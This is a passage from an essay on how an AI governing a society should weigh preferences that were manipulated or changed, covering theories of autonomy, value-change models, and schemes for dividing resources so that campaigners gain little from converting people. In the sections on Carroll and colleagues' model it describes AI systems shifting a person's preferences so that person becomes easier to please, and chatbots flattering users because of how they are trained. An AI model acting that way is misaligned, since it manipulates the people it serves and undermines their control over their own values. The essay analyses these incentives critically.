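Many of these accounts rely on the idea of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes as the independence and authenticity of the desires that move someone to act. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed that whether a desire is autonomous depends on the person's own attitude to how she came to have it. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes his conditions. The person must not have resisted the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

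Suppose a woman supports Sabbath closing because a campaigner showed her a faked study of crime. Her preference fails the test if she would have resisted had she known what he was doing. Christman (1993) admits in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, that irrelevant accidents could affect what someone would have done in a situation that never arose. He also says that a person can approve of a desire and disapprove of its history. For example, someone might love playing the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught them.

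In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) objects that Elster treats autonomy as whatever is left after removing the bad processes, and so can't explain what makes them bad. Colburn argues that they are bad because they depend on covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the person herself is necessarily unaware of. For example, the fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw why he believed it. But someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what she can afford knows what she is doing, and Colburn thinks this can even add to her autonomy.

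### Implanted values

Harry Frankfurt argued that if someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire and it fits the rest of her mind, she is responsible for acting on it, however she got it. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) responds with the case of an exceptionally nice person who has worked hard to become that way. Overnight, and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. On Frankfurt's view she is responsible, but Mele thinks she isn't. He proposes that a person isn't responsible for acting on new values if recent manipulation suddenly and radically replaced values she was responsible for having, and nothing left of those old values could lead her to act differently.

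This dispute is about blame, whereas an AI ruler would have to decide how much weight to give people's preferences. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* agrees with Frankfurt that how a person acquires her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility. Even if that is right, an AI could have a good reason to discount implanted values, because counting them would reward whoever implanted them.

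Mele's rule is also too narrow to be the only test for which preferences to discount. Few real conversions are so sudden or complete, and young children have no settled values for anyone to replace. Mele considers imaginary beings who come into existence as adults, with beliefs and values already in place, and leaves open whether they could be responsible for their first actions. He therefore requires only that a responsible person lack a certain kind of history. If an AI ruler used the same rule to decide whose preferences to count, a group could build a million minds that wanted policy A, and all of them would pass because they had no earlier values to override.

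### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann brought the question to AI alignment in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The distinction depends on how far the person whose values are changing directs the process, and on whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

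In Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz, listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it because she has joined a cult that uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley watches the jazz videos that an algorithm keeps recommending and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

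These tests give different results for four people who all want the shops closed on the Sabbath. Ruth changed her mind after hearing an honest argument. Sam talks every day to a chatbot that a campaign designed to praise him whenever he speaks well of the Sabbath. Miriam grew up in a strict faith and is content with it. Leo admired his neighbors' Sabbath and lived with them for a year, hoping to learn to love it.

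| | Would the person have resisted, knowing the process? | Was the influence hidden? | Did it suddenly replace settled values? | Could the person steer or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (argument) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sam (flattery) | Probably | Yes | No | Partly |
| Miriam (upbringing) | She says not | Partly | No | Not as a child |
| Leo (sought it out) | No | No | No | Yes, at least at first |

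Ruth passes every test. Sam fails Colburn's, but he might pass Christman's if he learned about the flattery and didn't mind. Leo seems to pass too, unless he wanted to join in mainly to be like his neighbors, in which case Elster's suspicion of conformity applies to him. A community can also make leaving much harder than joining, so Leo's later steps may not have been free even if his first one was.

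Miriam is the hardest case. She approves of her upbringing, but it may have taught her to approve. If her church also taught her that doubt was a sin, she may fail Christman's condition about self-reflection. Pérez de Calleja (2019) argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* that none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain what is wrong with a subtle kind of indoctrination whose victims reflect on their new values and endorse them. The paper proposes adding a condition about emotions. Ammann's criterion is strict enough to exclude Miriam, but a child in a secular home can't steer her upbringing either. Ammann treats the criterion as a starting point and names parenting and education as remaining challenges for it.

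### Using public deliberation as the standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether AI moves opinion in the same direction as a process that many people would accept as fair, which avoids judging each person's history. That process is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the policy questions again.

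The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behavior of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel.

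About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in these conversations too. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The six models had very similar effects.

The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chatbot conversations didn't. The spread of opinion rose slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would.

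The standard assumes that deliberative polls are a legitimate influence, but Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can choose the experts and write the briefing materials from a neutral position. They add that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, that polls go out of date, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They also warn against training models to match the benchmark.

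Checking a change of opinion against a deliberative poll also can't show whether any particular person was manipulated, because it compares only average shifts. A campaign of lies would pass this test if it pushed opinion the same way as deliberation, and an honest campaign that pushed the other way would fail. If a ruling AI used deliberative polls to decide which changes of opinion to count, rival groups would also fight over the briefing materials, because winning over a few authors could be worth more than winning over hundreds of voters.

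### Ignoring a preference or restoring the old one

If an AI can identify manipulated converts, it could ignore their preferences on the disputed question or count the preferences they held before the manipulation. These choices lead to very different results in the society where 480 people want A and 520 want B. The table shows how many of B's supporters A's side would have to manipulate, on average, to win.

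| Share of manipulation the AI detects | If it ignores those converts | If it restores their earlier preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| 50% | 28 | 42 |
| 90% | 38 | 210 |
| 100% | 41 | Impossible |

If the AI ignores manipulated preferences, A can win even if the AI detects all of them. Each detected convert adds nothing to A's total, but B still loses a supporter, so 41 conversions are enough. At 50 units each, the campaign takes 2,050 units, a small fraction of what A's supporters would gain. They could also win without making anyone want A, by manipulating 41 of B's supporters so clumsily that the AI disqualifies them.

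Ignoring the victims' manipulated preferences therefore silences them and rewards the manipulator. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, has a related worry that development officials who define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy are especially likely to dismiss what deprived people say about their own lives. A ruling AI could do the same to a whole class of people, leaving those with the worst histories with the least influence over policies meant to help them.

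Restoring the earlier preference is better on both counts. Courts often do something similar with wills, where an earlier valid will can take effect if a later one fails. But this is a fixed-date rule applied to one person, and it has the same drawback that the AI may serve a wish she no longer has. It also works only if there is an earlier preference to restore. Sam has one, but Miriam doesn't, because she has wanted the Sabbath kept for as long as she has had political preferences.

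### How campaigners would respond

Suppose the AI catches 90% of crude manipulation and restores people's earlier preferences. A crude method that used to cost 50 units per convert would now cost 500 per convert whose new preference counts. A subtler method that costs 200 units and escapes detection 80% of the time would cost 250, so campaigners who keep manipulating would switch to it. Honest argument, at 100 units per convert, used to cost twice as much as crude manipulation but would now be cheaper than either method. This is the strongest argument for testing how preferences were produced. Experiments have found that AI models' false claims persuade people about as well as accurate ones, so honest campaigners would benefit from the cost advantage.

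The benefit of discounting depends on the AI detecting manipulation without mistaking argument for it. Campaigners would also look for methods that pass the test. A movement could have recruits record, before their first meeting, that they had sought its influence. Or it could concentrate on children, if the test accepted the preferences of contented adults like Miriam.

Groups would also have a reason to attack the origins of their opponents' views. If the AI ignored manipulated people's preferences, A's supporters could win by convincing it, or whoever set its standards, that 41 of B's 520 supporters had been brainwashed. It would be worth spending up to about 1,170 units on each accusation. B's supporters would make accusations in return. Small religious groups would be easy targets because most people already find their upbringing strange.

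In 1977, a California judge placed five adult members of the Unification Church in the temporary custody of their parents, who believed the church had brainwashed their children. An appeals court stopped this, doubting that a court could decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had caused a conversion without also judging the faith.

Elster anticipates the objection that power-seekers would capture any institution for removing bad preferences, which would then do more harm than the preferences themselves. He reports Goodin's reply that people can filter their own preferences, and adds that public discussion might change preferences without anyone censoring them. Even if a perfect mind-reading AI could establish every cause of Miriam's faith, someone would still have to decide which causes justified discounting it.

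The AI could leave that decision to the person. It would tell Sam about the chatbot's design, ask him again, and change what it counted only if he changed his mind. The AI would not have to guess what he would have done, and someone could keep a love of the piano while condemning the teacher. A group would also gain nothing by accusing its opponents of having been manipulated unless the accused agreed. But the protection is modest, because if half of A's manipulated converts went back to B on learning what had happened, A's side could make up the loss by manipulating twice as many people. A movement could reduce the number it had to manipulate by warning its recruits that the AI would one day tell them they had been deceived.

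## Rules that let preferences keep changing

An AI that examines where preferences came from has to decide which changes in preference to accept. Its designers could avoid that decision by letting people's preferences change for any reason and limiting how the AI responds. They would still have to decide which of a person's successive preferences the AI should use to judge its actions. Carroll and colleagues studied this question for one person and one AI.

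### A model in which the goal can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action that affects the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues' version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each state has its own reward function. R(θ, t) is the score that someone in state θ would give to what happens at step t, even if the person is in a different state at that step. For instance, a sober man can have a view about how a bartender should treat him once he is drunk.

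A policy is best according to θ if it gives the highest expected sum of R(θ, t) over all the steps. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every state the person could reach. The person's possible selves then disagree about what the AI should do, and the model has no rule for choosing which of them the AI should obey.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a believer, and a step without them returns him to his normal state. In that state, he scores conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a believer, he scores conspiracy theories at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

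Suppose the AI maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first exposure loses 100 points, and each later exposure gains 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it keeps showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. An AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person would be more satisfied on average afterward than the AI could ever make them without it. An AI that governed for decades would have enough time to do this.

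Bob could have given a lower score if he really hated the idea. At −1,000, converting him wouldn't be worthwhile until the thirteenth step. But the believing Bob could then raise his own scores, the normal Bob could respond, and the bidding would never end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between a person's selves.

Diana's case has the same scores as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started she is glad of the nudge. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the scores can't produce both results, because the scores are identical. Supporters of Sabbath closing would say that their converts are like Diana, and opponents would say they are like Bob.

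### Eight objectives for the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several examples, including one adapted from Parfit about a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't writing, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. The assistant would therefore cause him to lose his initial preference by serving it.

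In the table, θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ their state at step t, and θₙ their state at the end. Bob starts in his normal state, and the AI plans at least three steps ahead unless the objective prevents it.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of R(θₜ, t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The sum of R(θₙ, t) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
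| Initial | The sum of R(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The sum of R(θ, t), averaged over the states he would probably have been in at each step if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The sum of R(θₜ, t), using only policies under which his states develop as they would if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
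| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | The sum of R(θ*, t), where θ* is one state the designers have chosen | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum, since every reachable state must score the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under the real-time objective, the person living through each moment judges it, which seems reasonable. The objective fails with Bob because the AI can change his preferences to make him easier to please.

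The final objective relies on hindsight, which is often wiser. But it gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate, because the earlier selves have no say. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step. With Derek, the AI encourages him to write until the last step and then stops, so that he wants to be a poet again when he gives the final verdict. A common way to train chatbots is to have people compare finished answers and to reward the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the final objective, which could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

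Derek shows that an AI that uses only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Using only initial preferences also risks lock-in. If Bob were a believer at the start, the AI would keep him one, and if he recovered, it would convert him again.

The natural-shifts objective avoids some of that lock-in by accepting changes that would have happened anyway. However, it doesn't reward the AI for helping someone become wiser than they would have been without it, and it still leads the AI to push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time prevents this by forbidding the AI to alter how his preferences develop, but in most of the paper's examples this means the AI can't do anything. An AI teacher under this rule couldn't give a pupil a love of reading that she wouldn't have developed by herself.

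A myopic AI, which looks only one step ahead, can't plan to change people's preferences slowly, but it will still influence them when the payoff is immediate. For example, it will keep serving clickbait, because it counts the click now and ignores the trust readers lose later. An AI that plans further ahead won't serve clickbait, but it has time to benefit from slow manipulation. Changing how far ahead the AI plans therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people.

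Under the privileged objective, the outcome depends on who chooses θ*. Carroll and colleagues place CEV in this category. Even if the choice is good, the person may not keep the chosen preferences. For example, an AI that took Derek's ambition as the standard would make him a poet who hated poetry.

ParetoUD is the most cautious. The AI first discards any policy that even one reachable self would score below inaction, leaving those with "unambiguous desirability" (the UD in the name). From these, it picks a Pareto efficient policy, meaning one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. No possible self ends up worse off than if the AI had done nothing. But one self's objection is enough to rule out a policy, so the AI would leave Diana on the couch.

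### When another citizen does the influencing

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society whose combined preferences change, but they don't develop this idea. Applying the model to citizens who influence one another extends it further, and the conclusions depend on how this is done. The main difference from the original model is that designers can choose the AI's objective but not the campaigners' objectives.

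Under the real-time objective, the AI switches to policy A as soon as A's supporters convert the 21 people they need for a majority in the 1,000-person society, so campaigning is as worthwhile as before. The same is true under the myopic objective, which removes the AI's reason to plan anyone's conversion but doesn't limit how far ahead A's supporters can plan.

The final objective could be worse. If the AI judges ten years of policy by what people want in the tenth, and it expects the campaign for A to succeed by then, it should adopt A in the first year. A movement could therefore gain power by convincing the AI that its victory was inevitable. Groups would also concentrate their efforts to change preferences near the end of the period. If the AI governed indefinitely, there would be no final preferences for it to use.

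The initial objective becomes a fixed-date rule when the AI applies it to a population, and it has the same benefits and drawbacks. Under the privileged objective, people would compete to influence whoever chooses the standard, rather than to change each other's preferences.

The effect of the natural-shifts objective depends on what "the AI does nothing" means. If it means that the AI stays idle while everyone else carries on, the 21 converts count in full, because this baseline excludes only the AI's own propaganda. If it means that the AI never came to power, the AI would govern by the preferences people would have developed in that other history. Converting someone in the real world wouldn't affect those preferences, so campaigning after the launch would gain nothing, but the preferences that counted could still change over the decades.

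This rule may be the most promising of the eight for preventing conversion incentives, but it would be strange to live under. The AI would have to predict decades of elections, books and friendships that never happened, and nobody could check its predictions. People born after the launch might have no counterpart in the predicted history. If everyone in the real world came to see that a policy was unjust, the AI would still keep it for as long as their counterparts didn't see the injustice.

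The choice of baseline also affects constrained real-time. If the baseline includes citizens' campaigns, the AI can't correct a campaign's lies, because that would move people's preferences away from where the lies were taking them. If the baseline is a world without the AI, the AI would have to reverse any preference changes caused by campaigns that its own power had encouraged, and it might have to run propaganda to do so.

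ParetoUD removes the incentive almost completely. Suppose shops stay open unless the AI acts. One person who could come to prefer open shops is enough to prevent Sabbath closing, however many converts A's supporters win. B's supporters don't need to campaign either. But the rule would also have let a single slaveholder block abolition if slavery continued unless the AI acted. Groups would therefore fight before the launch over what counted as the AI doing nothing.

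### Limiting how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran build directly on this model. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they don't think AI systems could avoid influencing people. They propose that an AI pursue its best estimate of someone's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person.

One limit is an influence budget. The designers compare the person's preferences with a baseline, such as the preferences the person would have developed with very little intervention. In education, the baseline might be the preferences a student would develop with a human tutor. The designers then cap both the gap from the baseline at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

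A similar budget for political campaigns would be hard to set. Converting 21 people raises support for A from 48% to 50.1%. A cap of two percentage points would stop that campaign, but if A had started at 49%, the same cap would still let it gain a majority. A cap tight enough to protect a narrow majority would rule out most ordinary persuasion.

The cap on the sum has a different problem. If the AI measured preferences annually, a 2.1-point shift that lasted ten years would use up 21 points of the budget. Any lasting change, including a growing conviction that slavery is wrong, would eventually exceed the budget, however slowly it came about. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences contain harms such as discrimination.

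Kanwal and Tran also propose that an AI shouldn't increase the factual errors that influence someone's preferences. Applied to campaigners, this rule would forbid faked studies about crime and the Sabbath but not appeals to values, because it excludes moral disagreement. They would also require the person to endorse the process when looking back at the end. But a successful conversion can produce that endorsement, which is the same weakness the final objective has.

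Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they expect the problem to be harder when many people influence one another.

The right response also depends on why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper about people whose moral judgments shift over time, argues that an AI should use someone's later answers if those answers reflect well-formed preferences, and may need to keep asking if they don't. So the AI would still need to know what caused each change, as it would under a test of origin.

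### Giving earlier selves a share of the vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves who may want different things. One example in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) is Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would meet her current standards but not the new ones. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had chosen differently.

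In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) considers a government that steers people's choices in ways that change their values. A common test of such a nudge is whether people who are thinking clearly would judge themselves better off afterwards. But a nudge can pass this test by changing the standards they use to judge. Pettigrew proposes that each person combine the scores of their different selves in a weighted average, and that a nudge is legitimate if this average favors it both before and after the nudge.

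For example, suppose a man scores life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts a child, he will come to score them at 4 and 128. He gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, so parenthood gets

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38,

compared with 12 for staying childless. After adopting, he will favor parenthood too, provided he gives his new self at least as much weight as his old one. The nudge is therefore legitimate, although he currently prefers not to be a parent. In a second case, he already prefers parenthood, by 128 to 120, but becoming a parent would lower both scores, to 12 and 8. Parenthood then averages only 99, compared with 120 for staying childless. The nudge fails, even though he would prefer parenthood before and after it.

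This is better than asking only the final self, but it still favors changes that produce intense preferences. In the first case, the nudge would pass if the new self scored parenthood at anything above 24. A sect that made its converts ecstatic could pass in the same way. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, which would rule out some conversions. But he is asking what is good for the person whose values change, and a convert's political preferences also affect everyone else.

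An AI could adapt the idea by splitting each convert's vote between their old and new views. If three quarters of the vote stays with B and one quarter goes to A, A's supporters in the 1,000-person society would need 81 converts instead of 21. At 50 units each, converting them would take 4,050 units, still far less than the 48,000 A's supporters would gain.

Giving old views more weight would deter more campaigns but also slow moral progress. With the same weights, a cause that began with less than a third of the public couldn't win even if everybody came to support it. The designers could reduce the weight of old views over the years, but that would reward groups willing to wait. Pettigrew would let each person set their own weights, within some moral limits, but he notes that many people have never thought about what their weights should be. The AI's designers would probably have to choose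 weights for those people.

### Keeping competition out of deliberation

The proposals so far mostly try to limit how an AI responds when preferences change. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested protecting the process that changes them. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and learn from one another, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pressures people to adopt whatever views help them win. He wants to decouple the two, so that competition can continue without affecting what people conclude.

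He thinks AI could make this much easier. Alice and Bob could each have an AI that earned money for them and kept them safe. They could take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, and then tell their AIs how to use the accumulated resources. This would be easier to arrange than a truce, which would require everyone to stop competing until the deliberation was over.

Christiano concedes that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. Alice and Bob need to talk to settle their differences and to learn things they would miss alone. But talking also lets each mislead the other or play on the other's fears. Each also has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, even if both would prefer to take their time.

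Christiano offers only partial solutions. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but they would stop learning from each other, and when they met again neither would know whether the other had become hostile. They could agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, and larger societies could divide into communities with similar agreements. He expects the result to be messy and doubts that full decoupling is possible. He also expects resistance from people who are good at persuasion or can afford a lot of advertising, and they may use those advantages while they still can.

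Wei Dai is more worried, because an AI could corrupt people's values without anyone intending it. Image-recognition systems can fail badly on pictures unlike those they learned from, and Dai suspects that human values are similarly unreliable in unfamiliar situations. An AI trying to help someone with a moral question might find an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

Dai also expects people to use AIs to change one another's values deliberately, and thinks attackers will have an advantage. An attacker's AI can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values, while a defender's AI has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. Blocking all outside messages would work, but it would also stop the person from learning anything. A zealot who thinks he has nothing left to learn would see that as a small sacrifice.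 People who are unsure of their values and open to good arguments would be the hardest to protect, because they would give up much more by blocking messages.

Even successful decoupling might not produce good values. Dai argues that modern habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest and competition, and that without such pressure they could drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check on foolish ideas, but sees little evidence that whole societies would get permanently worse. He guessed that people will lose about 20% of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, and Dai thought the loss could easily be more than half, though neither figure rests on data. Christiano's main concern is that people will lock in a bad view before they have had time to abandon it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

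Decoupling also depends on how the AI uses people's conclusions. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob each control their own resources, so Bob's share doesn't shrink if Alice changes her mind. If one AI instead combined their preferences into a single policy for both, every conversation about values would also be a political contest, even if they kept their other rivalries out of it.

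## Giving each person a fixed share of resources

In Christiano's example, Alice could change her mind without shrinking Bob's share because each of them controlled their own resources. An AI could extend this arrangement to everyone by assigning each person a fixed portion of the society's resources and using it as that person wishes. A majority could not take other people's portions.

People have suggested dividing different resources. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman has wondered whether everyone might get a share of a future AI model's computing power to use, resell or donate. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 essay, proposes entitling each person to one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than that would have to rent the extra from other people.

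*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares a basic income, which the state pays in cash, with a state investment fund and with "universal basic capital", which people own themselves. A group that won a majority could cut the income or redirect the fund, so groups would still have a reason to campaign under either system. Individually owned shares remove that reason only if the majority can't take them back.

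### What one convert is worth

In the 1,000-person society, A's 480 supporters needed 21 converts to win everything under majority rule. Suppose instead that the society divides its resources between the two policies, with each person directing 0.1%. A then gets 48%. If satisfaction rises in proportion to a policy's share, each supporter of A gets 48 units of satisfaction, compared with 100 if A got all the resources.

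Each convert moves another 0.1% of resources to A, which is worth 0.1 units to each of the original 480 supporters, or 48 units in total. Converting people is therefore no longer worthwhile at 50 units each, but it is at 10 units each, and A's supporters would then have no reason to stop at 21 converts.

| Converts | Gain under majority rule | Gain under shares | Cost at 50 each | Cost at 10 each |
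|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 48 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 960 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 21 | 48,000 | 1,008 | 1,050 | 210 |
| 100 | 48,000 | 4,800 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 520 | 48,000 | 24,960 | 26,000 | 5,200 |

In general, a convert is worth the group's fraction of the population times what each member would gain from complete victory. B's 520 supporters would gain 52 units per convert, so they would barely profit from a campaign at 50 units per convert. A sect of ten people would gain only one unit per convert. If opinion stood at 80 to 20, the larger group would gain 80 units per convert, although under majority rule it would have no reason to convert anyone. Fixed shares therefore protect a closely divided society much better than a lopsided one. If the division lasted forty years instead of four, all of these gains would be ten times as large.

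Fixed shares discourage a lone believer from recruiting converts. In the earlier example, a woman who thought A would benefit everyone valued victory at about 2,100 units, enough that she would recruit all 21 converts herself. Under shares, each convert is worth only about 2 units to her, so she wouldn't recruit anyone even at 10 units each. Leaders also can't gain more resources by making their followers more fervent, because a zealot directs the same 0.1% of resources as anyone else.

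### Bargaining can produce the same split

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed. Let x be the fraction of resources that goes to A, and suppose that failure would leave everybody with nothing. Each supporter of A gains 100x and each supporter of B gains 100(1 − x), so the AI looks for the x that maximizes

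x⁴⁸⁰ × (1 − x)⁵²⁰.

The maximum is where 480/x = 520/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.48. One convert would raise x to 0.481, so the incentive to convert people is the same as under fixed shares.

The match depends on satisfaction rising in proportion to resources. If the satisfaction of A's supporters rose only with the square root of x, the first exponent would fall to 240 and A would get 32%. People who are easily satisfied get less, so a movement would have a reason to teach its followers never to be content. The date of the bargain matters too; Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that many people might now get most of what they want from ordinary comforts, while people who were already very rich would mostly want things they could never have enough of.

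### People who care how others live

Shares work best for people who care mainly about their own lives, and less well against strong external preferences. Suppose A's supporters want a Sabbath that everyone keeps together, and their satisfaction rises with the square of A's share. At 48%, each of them gets only 23 units. If each conversion takes 50 units, the first 40 or so each gain the group less than that, but each gains more than the one before. Converting all 520 of B's supporters would take 26,000 units and gain the original supporters about 36,900, so they have reason to keep going until nobody disagrees. The full campaign would be worthwhile as long as conversions took less than about 71 units each on average.

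A group that wants others to act differently could trade with them instead of trying to change their preferences. Forethought expects large gains from deals between people with different values. For instance, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. Similarly, a church could pay its neighbors to keep the Sabbath, and would try to persuade a neighbor only if that cost less than paying her.

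But people who can make deals can also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over some of his resources. A protected share would give Alice the means to carry out the threat and make it harder for anyone to stop her.

### Spreading ideals and having children

The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objects that dividing resources equally among everyone alive would reward people for spreading their ideals and for creating more people who share them. He also thinks it would make the present generation oligarchs over later ones. He leans toward letting an aligned AI use resources wherever they do the most good, perhaps with rewards for people who had done good beforehand. He admits that people alive today might not agree to a plan that gave them no special treatment.

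Vanessa Kosoy, who favors equal division, replied that there is too little time before superintelligence for such a race to matter much. If it did matter, she said, people could agree not to race.

Her point about time is more convincing for births than for persuasion. Few people could raise a generation of supporters in a few years, though if newborns received shares, a group could gain some shares in nine months by having children. Persuasion by AI could be much faster, and its effect would only need to last until the resources were divided. A short wait before the launch also doesn't help if people can redirect their shares for decades afterward.

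A truce would be easier to keep under shares than under majority rule. A side that broke it and won 21 converts would gain 2.1% of the resources rather than all of them, so its rivals would have less to fear. Secret campaigns would still be hard to tell from ordinary conversation about values, and missionaries who recruit because their faith requires it might refuse to sign.

If each newcomer receives an equal share of the total, a group can also grow without persuading anybody. One new supporter raises A's fraction from 480 out of 1,000 to 481 out of 1,001, which is worth about 25 units to the original supporters. That is roughly half the value of a convert, because B loses no one. If A's couples had three children each and B's had two, A would direct 58% of resources in the next generation and 67.5% in the one after.

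The AI could prevent this by having children inherit their parents' shares. A large family would then divide the same resources among more people. But a group could still increase its share by saving. Forethought lists both saving and fertility as ways for some values to gain influence. If A's supporters reinvested a 2% annual return for a century while B's supporters spent theirs, A's supporters would go from holding 48% of the resources to 87%.

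Copying oneself, as the villain with a trillion uploads does, would be faster than either. In the discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, its author suggests treating all of a person's copies as one person. The author would also treat forcing one's offspring to share one's values as a possible human rights violation. A rule against forcing values on offspring would be much harder to apply, because every parent shapes a child's values to some extent.

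### Kosoy's separate utopias

Kosoy imagines that the AI would at least build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. People who agreed on a way of life could combine theirs, much as like-minded people form communities in Archipelago. She thinks most people don't care much about what happens far away from them, though they may pretend to. If the majority found gay sex disgusting and wanted to prevent it everywhere, a system that favored majorities would let them. Kosoy would rather accept distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life.

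Another participant asked why bargaining would lead to this, since many people might want the AI to simulate someone they hate to punish that person, with only the victim and a few others objecting. Kosoy answered with a two-round bargain.

The first round sets aside people's preferences about what others experience. Write a person's satisfaction as u(x, z, y), where x is what she experiences, z is what everyone else experiences, and y is everything that nobody can observe directly. The AI replaces this with

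max over z of u(x, z, y),

which scores each outcome as though everyone else's experiences were exactly as she would like. Suppose Bill scores a pleasant life at 10 and would add 20 if Carol suffered. The AI credits him with the 20 whatever happens to her, so her suffering can't raise his score. It would lower hers, so if nothing else is in dispute, the bargain gives both of them pleasant lives. The fallback in this round is that everyone dies, because Kosoy assumes that is what would happen if nobody built an aligned AI.

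In the second round, the AI uses people's real preferences, and the outcome of the first round becomes the fallback. Bill can ask Carol to suffer, but if she refuses, she keeps her pleasant life. Exchanges that benefit both sides are still possible. For example, if Alice's and Bob's utopias each contained something that its owner hardly wanted and the other found revolting, they could agree to give up both things.

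This would reduce the conversion incentive more than plain shares do. In the first round, the AI scores a church's members as though everyone else already kept the Sabbath, so converts don't help them. In the second, the church can pay people to keep the Sabbath. A convert would keep it without being paid, which saves the church that payment but gives it no power over anyone else.

Joe Collman noticed a gap in the scheme. Bill might want to watch a copy of Carol suffer in every detail, and the first round would leave this preference in because it is about Bill's own experience. Kosoy hopes further mathematical work can exclude such cases. The first round also leaves in wishes about things nobody observes. Kosoy would consider removing these for people with extreme preferences, but groups would then try to have their opponents classed as extreme.

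### Abuses inside a share

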